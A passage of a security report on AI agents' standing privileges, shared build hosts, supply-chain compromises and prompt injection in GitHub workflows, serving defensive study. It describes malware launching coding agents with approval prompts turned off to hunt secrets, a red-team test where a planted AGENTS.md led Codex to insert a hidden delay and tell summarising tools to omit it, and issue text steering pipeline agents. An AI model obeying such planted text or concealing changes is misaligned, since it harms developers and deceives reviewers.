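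Suppliers can also add permissions without the customer doing anything. AWS maintains the policies it supplies, and a role that uses one follows its current version. Any role with the June action policy therefore gained the August permissions automatically. This probably affected few customers, because AWS did not announce directed actions until six days after the edit. Smaller additions are routine. Classmethod's *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (2026) found that two successive versions of the agent's read policy had added read-only access to new services, including cost reports and private network connections. According to AWS's *Document history*, the agent's range also grew in November, when AWS added a way to connect all of a company's AWS accounts at once and a wider choice of actions in GitHub and other outside services.

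Often nobody is responsible for removing permissions an agent no longer needs. The developer who needed the permission has moved to other work, the administrator who granted it doesn't know whether the agent still uses it, and whoever removes it will be blamed if a repair fails. The tools can also make removal harder. Microsoft notes that Azure customers cannot remove individual permissions from an agent, only its access to whole resource groups, so withdrawing one permission means cutting the agent off from everything in the group.

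#### How common is excessive access?

According to Anthropic, which has the best figures, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code in June 2026 had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can start other commands. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

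Anthropic published these numbers to argue for auto mode, which suspends the broadest rules while it is on. Still, they are counts of what users did, and they reflect poorly on the product's older controls. They measure how often people waive approval, not how much access the agents have. A session in bypass mode inside an empty container may be safer than a Manual session under an administrator's account.

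Survey evidence is more limited. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) cites a survey by the security training organisation SANS in which 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in non-human identities, the accounts and credentials that programs use. This suggests that there are more permissions to review, but it doesn't show how many are excessive. At its December conference, AWS launched a service that gives every agent a verifiable identity, which should make agents easier to count.

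### The case for broad access

Faults in large systems rarely stay within one team's area. AWS quotes an engineer at the bank Capital One who says a customer login alone touches hundreds of components managed by many teams. An agent that could read only one team's logs might never find the cause. Western Governors University, another AWS customer, says the agent helped it resolve a disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours, partly by finding internal documentation that staff had overlooked.

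Both examples come from AWS's marketing, and the two-hour figure is an estimate of what would have happened without the agent. They mostly support giving agents broad read access. In the university's case, the agent helped by finding the cause, which does not require write access. Write access saves more time only if the agent can make the repair without waiting for a person, and AWS does not allow that.

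The argument for letting coding agents act with fewer permission prompts is mostly that the prompts interrupt people. Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of them, which suggests that many have stopped reading them. Customers who use auto mode also submit about 25% more code changes for review, although the keenest users may have been the first to adopt it. A stronger argument is that strict prompts can make people less safe. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because the constant requests were pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks altogether.

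That is a good argument for fewer prompts, but reducing prompts doesn't require giving the agent more access. Codex's default lets the agent work freely on the project's files inside a sandbox with no network. But much ordinary work needs the network, if only to install a dependency, and a developer who turns it on for this has little reason to remember to turn it off.

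## What sharing a host adds to the risk

A shared host runs programs for different people, teams or purposes, so an intrusion into one team's agent can also affect other teams. How easily it spreads depends on what the programs share, which may be an account and all its files, or little more than the kernel.

### What programs can share

| What two programs share | What one can do to the other | What would stop it |
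|---|---|---|
| Account | Read and change its files, or stop it | A separate account for each program |
| File system | Leave a file that the other later reads or runs | File permissions, or containers with no directory in common |
| Build cache | Plant a file that the other's build later uses | A separate cache, or read-only access for less trusted jobs |
| Container service | Start a container that can open the other's files | A container service that runs without root's power |
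| Kernel | Become root through a flaw in the kernel | Separate virtual machines |
| Network position | Connect to the other, or to internal services that trust the host | Firewall rules for each program |
| Machine credentials | Act in the cloud with the same permissions | A separate identity for each program |

Programs that share an account have the least protection from each other. On the example server, all three teams' builds run as "ci". Their containers protect the builds less than they might, because an account that controls the container service can also run commands inside other containers.

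An agent can affect another program even if the two never run at the same time because, as Goel points out, the agent's changes to files and settings outlast its run. For example, a coding agent that edits a shared settings file at midnight can break another team's build the next morning.

A shared kernel is a problem mainly when it has a flaw. In April 2026, researchers disclosed one called Copy Fail, which let an ordinary account become root. CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026), an advisory from the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, warned that it affected mainstream Linux distributions with kernels built since 2017. Someone had already published a working exploit, and CERT-EU knew of no distribution that had shipped a fixed kernel. Security staff at UCLA warned that an attacker in a compromised container could use the flaw to escape to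 the host. They also said that examining the disk might reveal nothing, because the attack altered programs only in memory.

Containers on one host can send each other data over the network unless an administrator restricts it. Docker compares them to physical machines plugged into the same switch. Any job on a self-hosted runner may also be able to connect to services that the company hides from the public internet. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, notes in its *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* that these runners can usually access internal networks.

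A cloud provider can assign a role to a whole virtual machine, and any program on that machine can then normally obtain the role's temporary credentials. If a remediation agent relies on this ambient authority, the other programs on the machine can normally use the same permissions.

### Reach as a graph

A list of each account's permissions understates what an intruder could do, because some permissions lead to others. A graph can show these links, with a point for each identity or resource, such as an account, a token or a file. An arrow runs from one point to another if whoever controls the first can use or obtain the second. An account's reach is every point someone can get to from it by following any number of arrows.

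Crandell (2026), in *Graph the Planet*, maps a 2025 attack on npm packages this way, with arrows labelled "ContainsCredentialsFor" running from a developer's computer to the secrets on it. Crandell advises defenders to find and remove the arrows that many paths depend on.

On the example server, one arrow runs from "ci" to the publishing token. Another runs from "ci" to the container service, and a third runs from the service to root, because the service can open any file on the host. Root leads to everything else on the server, including the developer's source-control token, the "ops" account and the storage volumes, so an intruder who takes over one team's build can reach all of it.

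The developer's account has no control over containers, but its reach is as large as that of "ci". The coding agent can submit a change with the developer's token, and the runner then builds that change, so the agent's code runs as "ci". The reach of "ops" is much smaller if it can only monitor and restart services and delete volumes. It could still do great harm by deleting volumes, which may hold all three teams' data.

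If the company switches to Docker's rootless mode, the container service runs under an ordinary account. The runner can still start containers, but not privileged ones that give access to the rest of the host. This removes the arrow from the container service to root.

| Starting point | Reach before the change | Reach after the change |
|---|---|---|
| "ci" | Everything on the server | The publishing token and all three teams' builds |
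| The developer's account | Everything on the server | The developer's files and repositories, plus the reach of "ci" |
| "ops" | The services and the storage volumes | The same |

The three teams' builds are still connected because they all run as "ci". To separate them, the company would need to give each team its own account and publishing token.

The table also leaves out a slower route. An intruder could use the publishing token to release a malicious version of one of the company's packages, then wait for the developer to install it. If the developer does, "ci" can reach the source-control token again. Rootless mode can't prevent this, because the package arrives as an ordinary download.

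An arrow shows that a step is possible, but not how likely it is or how long it takes. New arrows can appear without anyone changing a permission. For example, when Copy Fail became public, every account on an affected server had an arrow to root until the administrator patched the kernel or applied a workaround.

### How the risks add up

Suppose teams A, B and C each run one agent, and the chances that an attacker compromises these agents in a given year are 2%, 3% and 5%. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that the compromise of one agent doesn't make the compromise of the others more or less likely. If the agents run on separate hosts and share nothing else, team A's risk is 2%.

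If they share a host, and any compromise exposes all of it, team A is safe only in a year when all three agents are. The risk for each team is then:

1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 9.7%

Sharing the host makes team A's risk nearly five times what it was and nearly doubles team C's. The risk rises most for the team with the safest agent, which may not know how careless the other teams are.

The chance of at least one compromise somewhere in the company is 9.7% in both arrangements. A compromise of the shared host always exposes all three teams, whereas on separate hosts the chance that all three suffer one in the same year is only 0.003%.

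Most real hosts are somewhere in between. If a compromise of any other team's agent has a 50% chance of spreading to team A, team A's risk of compromise is 1 − 0.98 × 0.985 × 0.975, or about 5.9%, counting only direct spread.

The three agents' risks are not independent if the agents install the same dependency, because one malicious release can then compromise them all. Suppose such a release accounts for one percentage point of each agent's risk and the rest is independent. On separate hosts, the chance that all three teams suffer a compromise in the same year rises from 0.003% to about 1%. On the shared host, each team's risk falls from 9.7% to about 7.9%, because more of the compromises happen in the same year. However the three risks are related, this figure must lie between 5%, team C's own risk, and 10%, the sum of the three. A common dependency therefore makes the shared host compare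 better, but mainly because separate hosts then protect the teams less.

An attack can spread largely through a few common dependencies. The cloud security company Wiz studied the attack that Crandell mapped, and its report, *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025), traces over 60% of the infections to two packages.

### How many of the infected machines were runners

The malware in that attack copied secrets and settings from infected machines into public GitHub repositories, where researchers could count them. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, reports that 59% of 6,943 compromised machines were build runners rather than personal workstations.

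The report that gives the 59% figure doesn't explain how GitGuardian got from the repositories to 6,943 machines, or how it identified the runners among them. In its first analysis, in November 2025, GitGuardian estimated that about 20% of the compromised machines were GitHub runners. It based this on the environment variables in 20,649 of the repositories, since build systems set variables with recognisable names. The 59% includes runners from every build system, which explains some of the difference. But Wiz found that GitHub's runners were far more common than the others, so GitGuardian probably also changed how it counted machines.

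Wiz analyzed about 24,000 files of environment variables, around half of them unique, and concluded that 23% of infections were on developers' machines. In both studies, most of the infected machines weren't personal ones. Both may overcount runners, because a pipeline that gets a new machine for every job can look like many machines. Neither shows how many of the runners served more than one team, or what share of all runners the attack reached.

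Many of the machines also held a lot of credentials, each of which could add an arrow to the graph. GitGuardian's breakdown by machine shows that 44% held more than ten secrets, but the text of its full report gives about 30%. Only about one in nine of the distinct secrets still worked when GitGuardian tested them, though some owners had probably revoked theirs by then.

### Harder cases

#### Separate containers with one cache

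Two builds can run in separate containers or virtual machines and still share a build cache, which stores downloaded dependencies and other files that are slow to recreate. According to GitHub's *Dependency caching*, GitHub shares caches by branch, not by job identity. If one job saves an altered dependency to the cache, a second job with access to the cache restores it unchanged and may run it with the second job's permissions. A container doesn't prevent this, because the build itself retrieves the file.

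GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that before June 2026, some jobs that outsiders could influence were able to write to the cache of a repository's main branch. A more trusted job could later restore what they had written. In May 2026, attackers combined this with two other weaknesses to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

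GitHub now gives such jobs read-only access to that cache. Because they can still read it, GitHub advises developers never to store secrets there. Trusted jobs can also still write files that other trusted jobs will use. Some caches have also been shared between repositories. Depot, which provides build services, announced in *GitHub Actions cache is now scoped by repository* (2025) that it had stopped letting repositories in the same organisation read each other's cache entries.

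#### Separate hosts with one credential

If teams A and B move to separate servers but keep using the same source-control token, an intruder on either server can still change any repository the token can write to, so the move does not protect those repositories.

The harm depends on the type of token. According to GitHub's *Compromised runners*, a job's repository token works only in that repository, but a classic personal access token gives access to all its owner's personal repositories and every repository the owner can access through their organisations. GitHub advises developers never to use a classic token in a workflow. If a job needs a second repository, GitHub suggests a deploy key, which gives access to only that repository.

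Having separate servers prevents an intruder on team A's server from directly reading team B's local files or stopping its programs. But if team B's server builds code from a repository that the token gives write access to, the intruder can submit a change and have team B's runner execute it.

#### One developer's laptop with several agents

A laptop with only one user still counts as a shared host if its agents serve different purposes, such as working on the company's payment system and on a hobby game. These agents are less well separated than those on the example server because they normally all run under the developer's account. A malicious dependency in the game could therefore use the developer's token for the payment system.

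Fewer people depend on a laptop than on a build server, and a laptop usually gives access only to what one developer can reach. For a senior engineer with administrator roles, that may still include most of the company's systems. The developer could run the game in its own virtual machine, or at least under a separate account without the company's credentials.

### The case for sharing

The most obvious reason to share a host is cost. Microsoft's *Manage runners* notes that self-hosted runners can use machines a company already pays for. Builds also tend to come in bursts, so if three teams each had a server, the servers would probably sit idle for much of the day. A single larger server can run builds for whichever team is busy.

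Sharing also saves time. Tools and dependencies can stay on a self-hosted runner's disk between builds. With a common cache, one team can reuse what another has already downloaded.

A shared server is also simpler to patch. When a flaw like Copy Fail appears, the administrator has one kernel to update, whereas with three separate servers somebody may forget one. One well-maintained server could therefore be safer than three neglected ones. Microsoft says the owner of a self-hosted runner is responsible for updating its operating system and other software, so the company has to do this work itself.

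But the maintenance would have to be much better to offset the risk that sharing adds. In the example with independent risks, it would have to cut every agent's risk by about 80% to bring team A's risk back to 2%, or by about half to bring team C's back to 5%. Patching alone is unlikely to achieve reductions that large, because it doesn't stop a developer from installing a malicious dependency or an agent from following a planted instruction.

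Cost is a stronger argument, but mostly for sharing hardware. Each team could have its own virtual machine on the same physical server, though the company would need more memory and disk space and would have three operating systems to patch. Separate virtual machines may not be worthwhile for three small teams that trust one another and hold no valuable credentials. They probably are worthwhile on the example server, where a publishing token and a developer's source-control token are on the same disk.

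## How a compromised dependency spreads through a privileged agent

An attacker may be able to get onto a company's build server without breaking into it, by altering a package that the server's agents already use, publishing the new version and waiting for an agent to install it.

### The usual sequence

These attacks usually follow five steps, and standing privilege helps the attacker at every one:

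1. The attacker alters a package or tool that people trust. This normally requires a credential that can publish new versions, and a publishing token that works all year gives attackers all year to steal it.
2. An agent installs or updates the package, which runs the attacker's code. The agent has lasting permission to install software, so nobody has to approve the new version.
3. The code runs under the agent's account and gets all of that account's permissions, including those the current task doesn't need.
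4. The code looks for credentials and copies them. The attacker can't control when an agent will install the package, but credentials that stay on the host between tasks are there whenever it happens.
5. The attacker uses the copies to enter other systems for as long as the credentials stay valid. If one of them can publish another package, the sequence starts again.

Suppose a build on the example server installs an altered package that it needs only for tests. The package's install script runs as "ci", so it can copy the company's publishing token, even though the tests don't need it. The attacker can then use the token to send the company's customers an altered version of its software. If the pipeline requested a token only when it was ready to publish, there would be no token to copy during the tests, though the script could still leave altered files for a later build to pick up.

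### Nx

Nx, an open-source build tool, had 4.6 million weekly downloads on npm in August 2025 (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, 2025). According to the security site BeyondMachines, a flaw was introduced into one of the project's GitHub workflows on August 21. Attackers exploited it by proposing a code change with a specially written title, and obtained the token used to publish Nx to npm.

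The attackers used the token to publish eight malicious versions. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, puts the start of the attack at about 10:32 p.m. UTC on August 26. The versions were live for five hours and 20 minutes according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware*, but for four hours according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx post-mortem.

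The packages contained an install script that searched for GitHub and npm tokens, login keys, secrets in environment variables and cryptocurrency wallets. The script also looked for AI coding tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and prompted any it found to search for sensitive files. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares this to "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted programs already on a machine.

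The script started the AI tools with settings that turned off their approval prompts, according to the security company Hive Pro. A developer who had kept an agent in its strictest permission mode was therefore no better protected, because the script set the mode when it started the agent.

The script then created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the stolen data there, so the attackers didn't need a server to receive it. Wiz found over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of valid cloud and npm credentials, and about 20,000 files in the leaked data.

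#### The second wave

Researchers disclosed a second wave of attacks on August 28, more than a day after the malicious versions were removed. Attackers were using the stolen GitHub tokens to rename organisations' private repositories and make them public. They also copied these repositories into other compromised accounts, so the code would remain available after its owners made the originals private again. Infosecurity Magazine reported that thousands of such repositories had appeared on GitHub.

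The attackers mostly used long-lived tokens that developers had obtained by logging in to GitHub's command-line tool. Hive Pro reports that more than 1,700 users were affected and that many of the stolen tokens stayed valid for days. A token that expired at the end of the working day would have been useless in the second wave.

Nx has since adopted npm's trusted publishing, which replaces a pipeline's stored token with a short-lived credential for each release. This protects npm packages but not everything else a project distributes. On May 18, 2026, someone published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for the VS Code editor with over 2.2 million installations. According to StepSecurity, the company where Kurmi works, the malicious version ran within seconds of a developer opening any project and collected credentials from sources including GitHub, npm, AWS and the password manager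 1Password.

### Trivy and LiteLLM

Trivy scans software for known security flaws, and many teams run it in their build pipelines. On March 19, 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP took control of its releases. NopalCyber's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) attributes the break-in to credentials that still worked after an earlier, incomplete attempt to replace them.

A pipeline often refers to an outside tool by a version label, called a tag, which the tool's owner can move to different code. TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 tags for Trivy's main pipeline step and all seven for a related step. Pipelines that used those tags began to run the attackers' code without any change to their own files. The release information showed no change either, according to Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM*. The group also published an infected version of the Trivy scanner through Trivy's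 official channels.

A scanner has to read a project's files, and it often runs in a pipeline that also holds credentials for publishing or deployment. If the scanner and a credential are in the same job, malicious code in the scanner can usually copy the credential. So a team that adds a security tool to a pipeline may unintentionally give the tool's supplier access to everything in the job.

On March 24, the attack reached LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs use language models from different companies. TeamPCP published two malicious versions on PyPI, Python's public package registry. Anyone who installed either version between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC got malware that stole credentials. A machine that runs LiteLLM is an attractive target because it often holds keys to several AI services.

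According to the research site OpenSourceMalware, the group compromised five suppliers' ecosystems in roughly five days, all through one credential that was never fully revoked after a February incident. That incident was probably the repository takeover that Pillar Security describes at Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy. In under 45 minutes, the attacker used a token to delete 97 releases and publish a malicious editor extension. Like the Nx malware, the extension contained code that used local coding agents to collect secrets.

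The TeamPCP campaign is the clearest case of standing privilege causing harm after its purpose had ended. The attackers got in with an old credential that Aqua no longer needed because it had replacements.

### The malicious Claude Code extension

From 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time on October 29, 2026, the extension marketplace for Cursor, an AI code editor, offered a malicious version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Cursor said up to 5,000 users were affected, according to Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026).

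The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes its main purpose as lasting remote access through SSH, a standard way to log in to another computer. The code added the attacker's key to the list of keys that could log in as the user. It then connected to the attacker's server, retrying about once a minute if the connection failed, and installed files to restart itself after a reboot.

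It also sent the attacker some details of the machine, including the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. The attacker could tell from the names alone which machines were worth coming back to.

On most of the affected machines, the attacker probably couldn't log in. The key only works if the computer accepts SSH logins, and turning these on requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Macs and Windows computers. The code also happened to contain a mistake that often made it skip this step on Macs. Least privilege helped by denying the extension administrator rights, but it would not have helped on a machine where the editor ran as an administrator or SSH was already on. Engineers normally manage Linux servers through SSH, so a similar extension on the example server would probably not need to turn it on.

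Early reports placed the malicious version on Open VSX, a separate marketplace that several code editors use. Phorion, the security company that found the extension, corrected this when it revised its report on October 31, according to Menow's *Claude Code*. Cursor has no evidence that Anthropic's official distribution was affected.

Checking who published the extension, as is usually advised, would not have helped, because the listing was the official one. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, quoted by Help Net Security, adds that agents and automatic updates, rather than people, increasingly install such software. An agent could check a publisher's name more reliably than a tired developer, but it would have found the correct name here.

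### Dependencies that alter an agent's instructions

Many projects contain a file of instructions for coding agents, such as how to run the tests or format the code. Codex reads its instructions from files named AGENTS.md and treats them as trusted, like a project's other settings. A dependency that runs during a build may be able to write to the directory that holds such a file, and so change the agent's instructions.

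NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, tested a compromised dependency. The team wrote a malicious library for a small program that printed a greeting, then asked Codex to change the greeting. Codex worked in an isolated environment without internet access. When the library detected that it was running in that environment, it wrote a new instruction file.

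The file told Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and keep quiet about it. Codex added the delay and left a comment in the code asking any AI tool that summarised the change not to mention the delay. A developer who read only the summary might have approved the change as an ordinary edit to the greeting.

OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack adds little to the risk of a dependency that is already compromised. This seems right as far as access goes, because the library was already running code beside the agent and could have edited the program directly. NVIDIA accepts that the attack depends on the library already running code there.

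The instruction file mainly makes the change harder to notice. If the library had edited the program itself, Codex might have noticed an unexplained edit and reported it. Instead, the new instructions had Codex make the edit as part of its own work and describe it misleadingly. The environment had no internet access, but the change still got out through the agent's normal output. OpenAI's answer gives too little weight to this, although a reviewer who read the code would still see the delay. Spotting it is harder in a change to thirty files than in a program of a few lines.

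An altered instruction file does more harm on a persistent host. NVIDIA's test used a fresh environment for the task, so the file would normally disappear when that environment was deleted. On the example server, the file could remain in the developer's project and affect the next night's work, even after the developer had removed the library.

NVIDIA recommends pinning dependencies to exact versions, protecting instruction files and watching for unexpected changes to them. The test was a single demonstration with a custom-made library, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often Codex would follow instructions in such a file.

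### Projects that run code when opened

Some of a project's files can run code before the agent receives a request. When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, a coding agent normally asks whether to trust the project. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examined what happens after the developer agrees.

A project's settings can define a local connector, a program that Codex starts on the developer's machine. Datadog found that Codex started the connector as soon as the project opened, whether or not the task needed it. Claude Code automatically runs Git, a source-control program, to gather information about a project. Datadog found that a project's settings could make Claude Code run a program from the project's files instead of Git.

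Neither route required a response from the model or approval of a command. Both took effect before the agent would have asked for permission, so its permission mode made no difference.

OpenAI had already closed a more obvious route by making the user review each project hook before Codex can run it, and again if the hook's definition changes. Hooks, which both agents support, are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. The review doesn't cover the contents of scripts that a hook refers to, so a dependency could change a script later without triggering another review.

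Attackers have already used hooks this way. Datadog mentions three malicious npm packages that installed Claude Code hooks, which ran each time the developer reopened the affected project. The developers may well have been right to trust those projects at first, but trust in a folder continues after its contents change, which makes it a form of standing privilege that a dependency can exploit.

Datadog advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in disposable environments without sensitive credentials. Datadog has a commercial reason to stress these attacks because it is developing a product to block them, but following the advice requires no product. This advice is also more realistic than telling developers to open only projects they trust, since they often have to open a project to find out what is in it.

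### Plugins that weren't really pinned

Pinning is the usual protection against moved tags such as Trivy's. The user specifies a commit hash instead of a tag. The hash is a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the code. Marketplaces for coding-agent plugins use the same method. Someone reviews a plugin, the marketplace records the hash of the reviewed snapshot, and agents should install only that snapshot.

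In September 2026, Air Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in this system. The company found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the pinned snapshot but didn't check that they had received it, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026).

Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, traces the flaw in the first three agents to an ambiguity in Git. A branch (a named line of development) can have a name that looks like a commit hash, and if the name matches a hash, Git may choose the branch. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make an agent install different code while the agent reported that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a similar flaw with a different cause. The fix is a single check that the snapshot received is the one the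 agent requested.

Automatic updates made the flaw worse because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace moved its pin to a newer snapshot, the attacker's code could reach people who had installed the plugin months earlier and done nothing since.

But the attack worked only if the attacker controlled the plugin's repository and the service hosting it allowed branch names that look like hashes. GitHub, which hosts a large share of open-source code, rejects such names, while Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub cited this restriction in response to the report, and the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts.

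An attacker could realistically gain control of a repository. In separate research, Air Security found that 925 skills (packaged instructions and tools for agents) had been hijacked from their original maintainers and had reached 134,000 agents. Air Security sells its own plugin marketplace, and its researchers demonstrated Plugin4Shell with exploits they built themselves.

| Agent | Response to Plugin4Shell |
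|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released in June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported by late September |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it |

According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 don't mention the fix. A company that uses release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to hurry with this one. Automatic updates can deliver an attacker's code, but they also deliver fixes like this, so turning them off everywhere would be a poor response.

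### Why removing the package isn't enough

Uninstalling a malicious package deletes the package's own files. By then its code may have created other files, copied credentials or changed accounts on remote services.

| What remains | Example | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | The GitHub tokens from the Nx attack | Revoke them at the service that issued them |
| Programs that start with the computer | The scripts from the October extension | Delete them or rebuild the machine |
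| A key that lets the attacker log in | The SSH key from the October extension | Remove it from the list of accepted keys |
| Changed settings | The Claude Code hooks from malicious npm packages | Restore the settings from a clean copy |
| Copies of private code | The repositories in the second Nx wave | Delete any copies they control and replace every secret in the code |

The Nx malware also added a shutdown command to victims' shell startup files, so opening a new terminal would turn off or restart the computer. That damage was obvious, but a subtle change to an agent's instruction file could go unnoticed for much longer.

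Revoking a token may not end an attacker's access. The security company Knostic describes malicious VS Code extensions that create a separate route into the developer's GitHub account that still works after the developer uninstalls the extension, changes the password and revokes the original token. The developer also has to check what else has access to the account.

If a developer replaces a password on a machine that the attacker still controls, the attacker may be able to copy the new one. Cursor advised affected users to isolate the machine, consider rebuilding it, and use a different, trusted one to replace every credential the infected machine could reach. It advised this even though the extension had collected only the names of environment variables, because an attacker who later logged in could have read the values.

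Replacing every credential is harder than it sounds. GitGuardian's data on an earlier attack suggests that infected machines quite often hold more than ten secrets. Suppose a host has 12, and the staff have a 98% chance of finding and properly revoking each one, independently of the others. The chance that they get all 12 is:

0.98¹² ≈ 78%

So even a careful team would miss at least one credential about a fifth of the time. The numbers are invented, but Aqua's experience shows how much one missed credential can matter. Short-lived credentials reduce the risk because any that the team misses soon expire.

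A compromised package takes more work to clean up on a shared host. The "ci" account can gain control of the whole example server, so if an altered package ran as "ci", all three teams would have to treat their credentials as stolen, not just the team whose build installed the package. So would the developer whose coding agent was running there.

### What AI agents add

Install scripts could already do most of this, since they can read a file of tokens and send it somewhere without a language model. TeamPCP's attack on Trivy spread through ordinary build pipelines. The October extension used Claude Code's name, but the backdoor it installed didn't depend on the agent. Even the Nx malware, which used AI tools, was already running under the developer's account and could have searched the same files itself.

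These cases suggest that standing credentials have so far caused more damage than anything specific to AI. A company that removed its coding agents but left a publishing token on its build server would still be exposed to the kind of theft TeamPCP carried out.

Still, coding agents make some of the five steps easier. They can install software at any hour, often with no one watching. A developer who installs a package by hand may notice an odd name or warning. An agent may detect these signs too, but it can install packages on many machines within minutes of a malicious release, before anyone has reported it.

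Agents also bring new kinds of dependency. Besides packages, teams now have to review plugins, skills, hooks, connectors and instruction files, and the checks on these are newer. Plugin4Shell affected four major agents because all four left out the same simple comparison. Connectors also tend to bring more credentials onto a developer's machine.

The most distinctive change is that ordinary text can now do some of what malicious code does. Security tools can search a package for code that reads password files or contacts an unknown server. Gooding and colleagues report that an AI-powered scanner flagged the Nx malware. An instruction to add a line to a program and leave it out of the summary is harder to recognise as an attack, especially in a file that is supposed to contain instructions. The agent then writes the harmful code itself and submits it with the developer's permission.

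## How untrusted text can steer an agent in a build pipeline

Anyone with a GitHub account can send text to a public project by opening an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change for the project's developers to accept or reject). Many projects now run an agent in their build pipeline that reads these as they arrive, then labels the issue, reviews the change or writes a reply. A stranger can therefore send text to a program that holds some of the project's permissions. Security researchers call it prompt injection when the stranger writes that text to make the model follow the stranger's instructions.

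### A stranger's words and the workflow's permission

Like Tymshare's compiler, the agent in this position is a confused deputy, because it acts on a stranger's text with the workflow's permissions. Researchers got agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub to reveal credentials this way, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

Suppose the company with the example server publishes one of its packages as open source and adds an agent to sort the incoming issues. If the agent's job uses the shared runner, it runs as "ci". A stranger who can steer the agent into running commands then gets the access "ci" has, which includes all three teams' builds.

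A compromised dependency contains the attacker's code, which the host runs every time. Planted text is less reliable because the model may not follow it, but the attack is much easier to carry out. TeamPCP needed a working credential to alter Trivy, while opening an issue takes only a free account. Pinning dependencies doesn't protect against planted text, because there is no package to pin. An attacker can also combine the two methods by planting text that gets an agent to install the attacker's package.

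### Text that reaches an agent or a later script

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes two patterns. In prompt-to-agent injection, untrusted text enters the prompt of an agent that has tools, and the agent may misuse them. In prompt-to-script injection, the text influences a model's answer, and an ordinary script later in the workflow acts on that answer, so the model itself needs no tools.

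A workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository put the title and body of each new issue into a prompt that asked Codex to choose labels, and a script then applied whatever labels came back. The script on its own could probably do little harm beyond mislabeling an issue.

GitHub's template for summarising new issues was more dangerous. It pasted the model's summary directly into a command, so the runner could run part of the summary as a further command. GitHub corrected the template in February 2026, but 93 of the workflows that Wang and colleagues later flagged still used the old version, because fixes to a template don't reach the copies developers have already made.

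Pasting untrusted text into a command is dangerous even without a model. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes at least 83 posts with hidden commands that someone sent to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on September 1. The hidden commands could run only where a workflow inserted the post's text straight into a command, and researchers found evidence that they ran in two cases. When a model passes the text along, the mistake is harder to spot because the text appears to come from the project's own tool.

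### How the tool traces a stranger's text

Wang and colleagues built a program called TaintAWI that looks for both patterns by reading workflow files, without running them. It works roughly as follows:

1. It marks every field that an outsider can write, such as an issue's title.
2. It follows the marked text through the workflow's variables, files and jobs.
3. If marked text enters a prompt, it marks the model's answer as well.
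4. It records a possible flaw if marked text reaches the prompt of an agent with tools, or if a marked answer reaches a script that can change something.
5. It discards the flaw if some check prevents outsiders from starting the job.

In the Codex example, the tool would mark the issue's title and follow it into the prompt, then mark the labels that Codex returned and follow them into the script. Marking a model's answer overstates the danger, since the model can read hostile text and still answer properly. But without this step, the tool found only 103 of the 496 flaws that the researchers confirmed.

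TaintAWI does not count a prompt that warns the model about injection as a defense. The model receives the warning alongside the attacker's text, and nothing forces it to follow the warning instead of that text.

The researchers ran the tool on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. In 881 workflows, a stranger's text had a path to an agent or a script, but checks on who could start the job blocked 362 of these, leaving 519 potential flaws. The researchers reviewed each one by hand and confirmed 496 as exploitable under their threat model, in which the attacker can open issues, propose changes and comment, but cannot edit the workflow or read its secrets. Nobody had previously reported 343 of the 496. The confirmed flaws included 419 prompt-to-script and 103 prompt-to-agent, with 26 counted as both.

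### What the sample shows about prevalence

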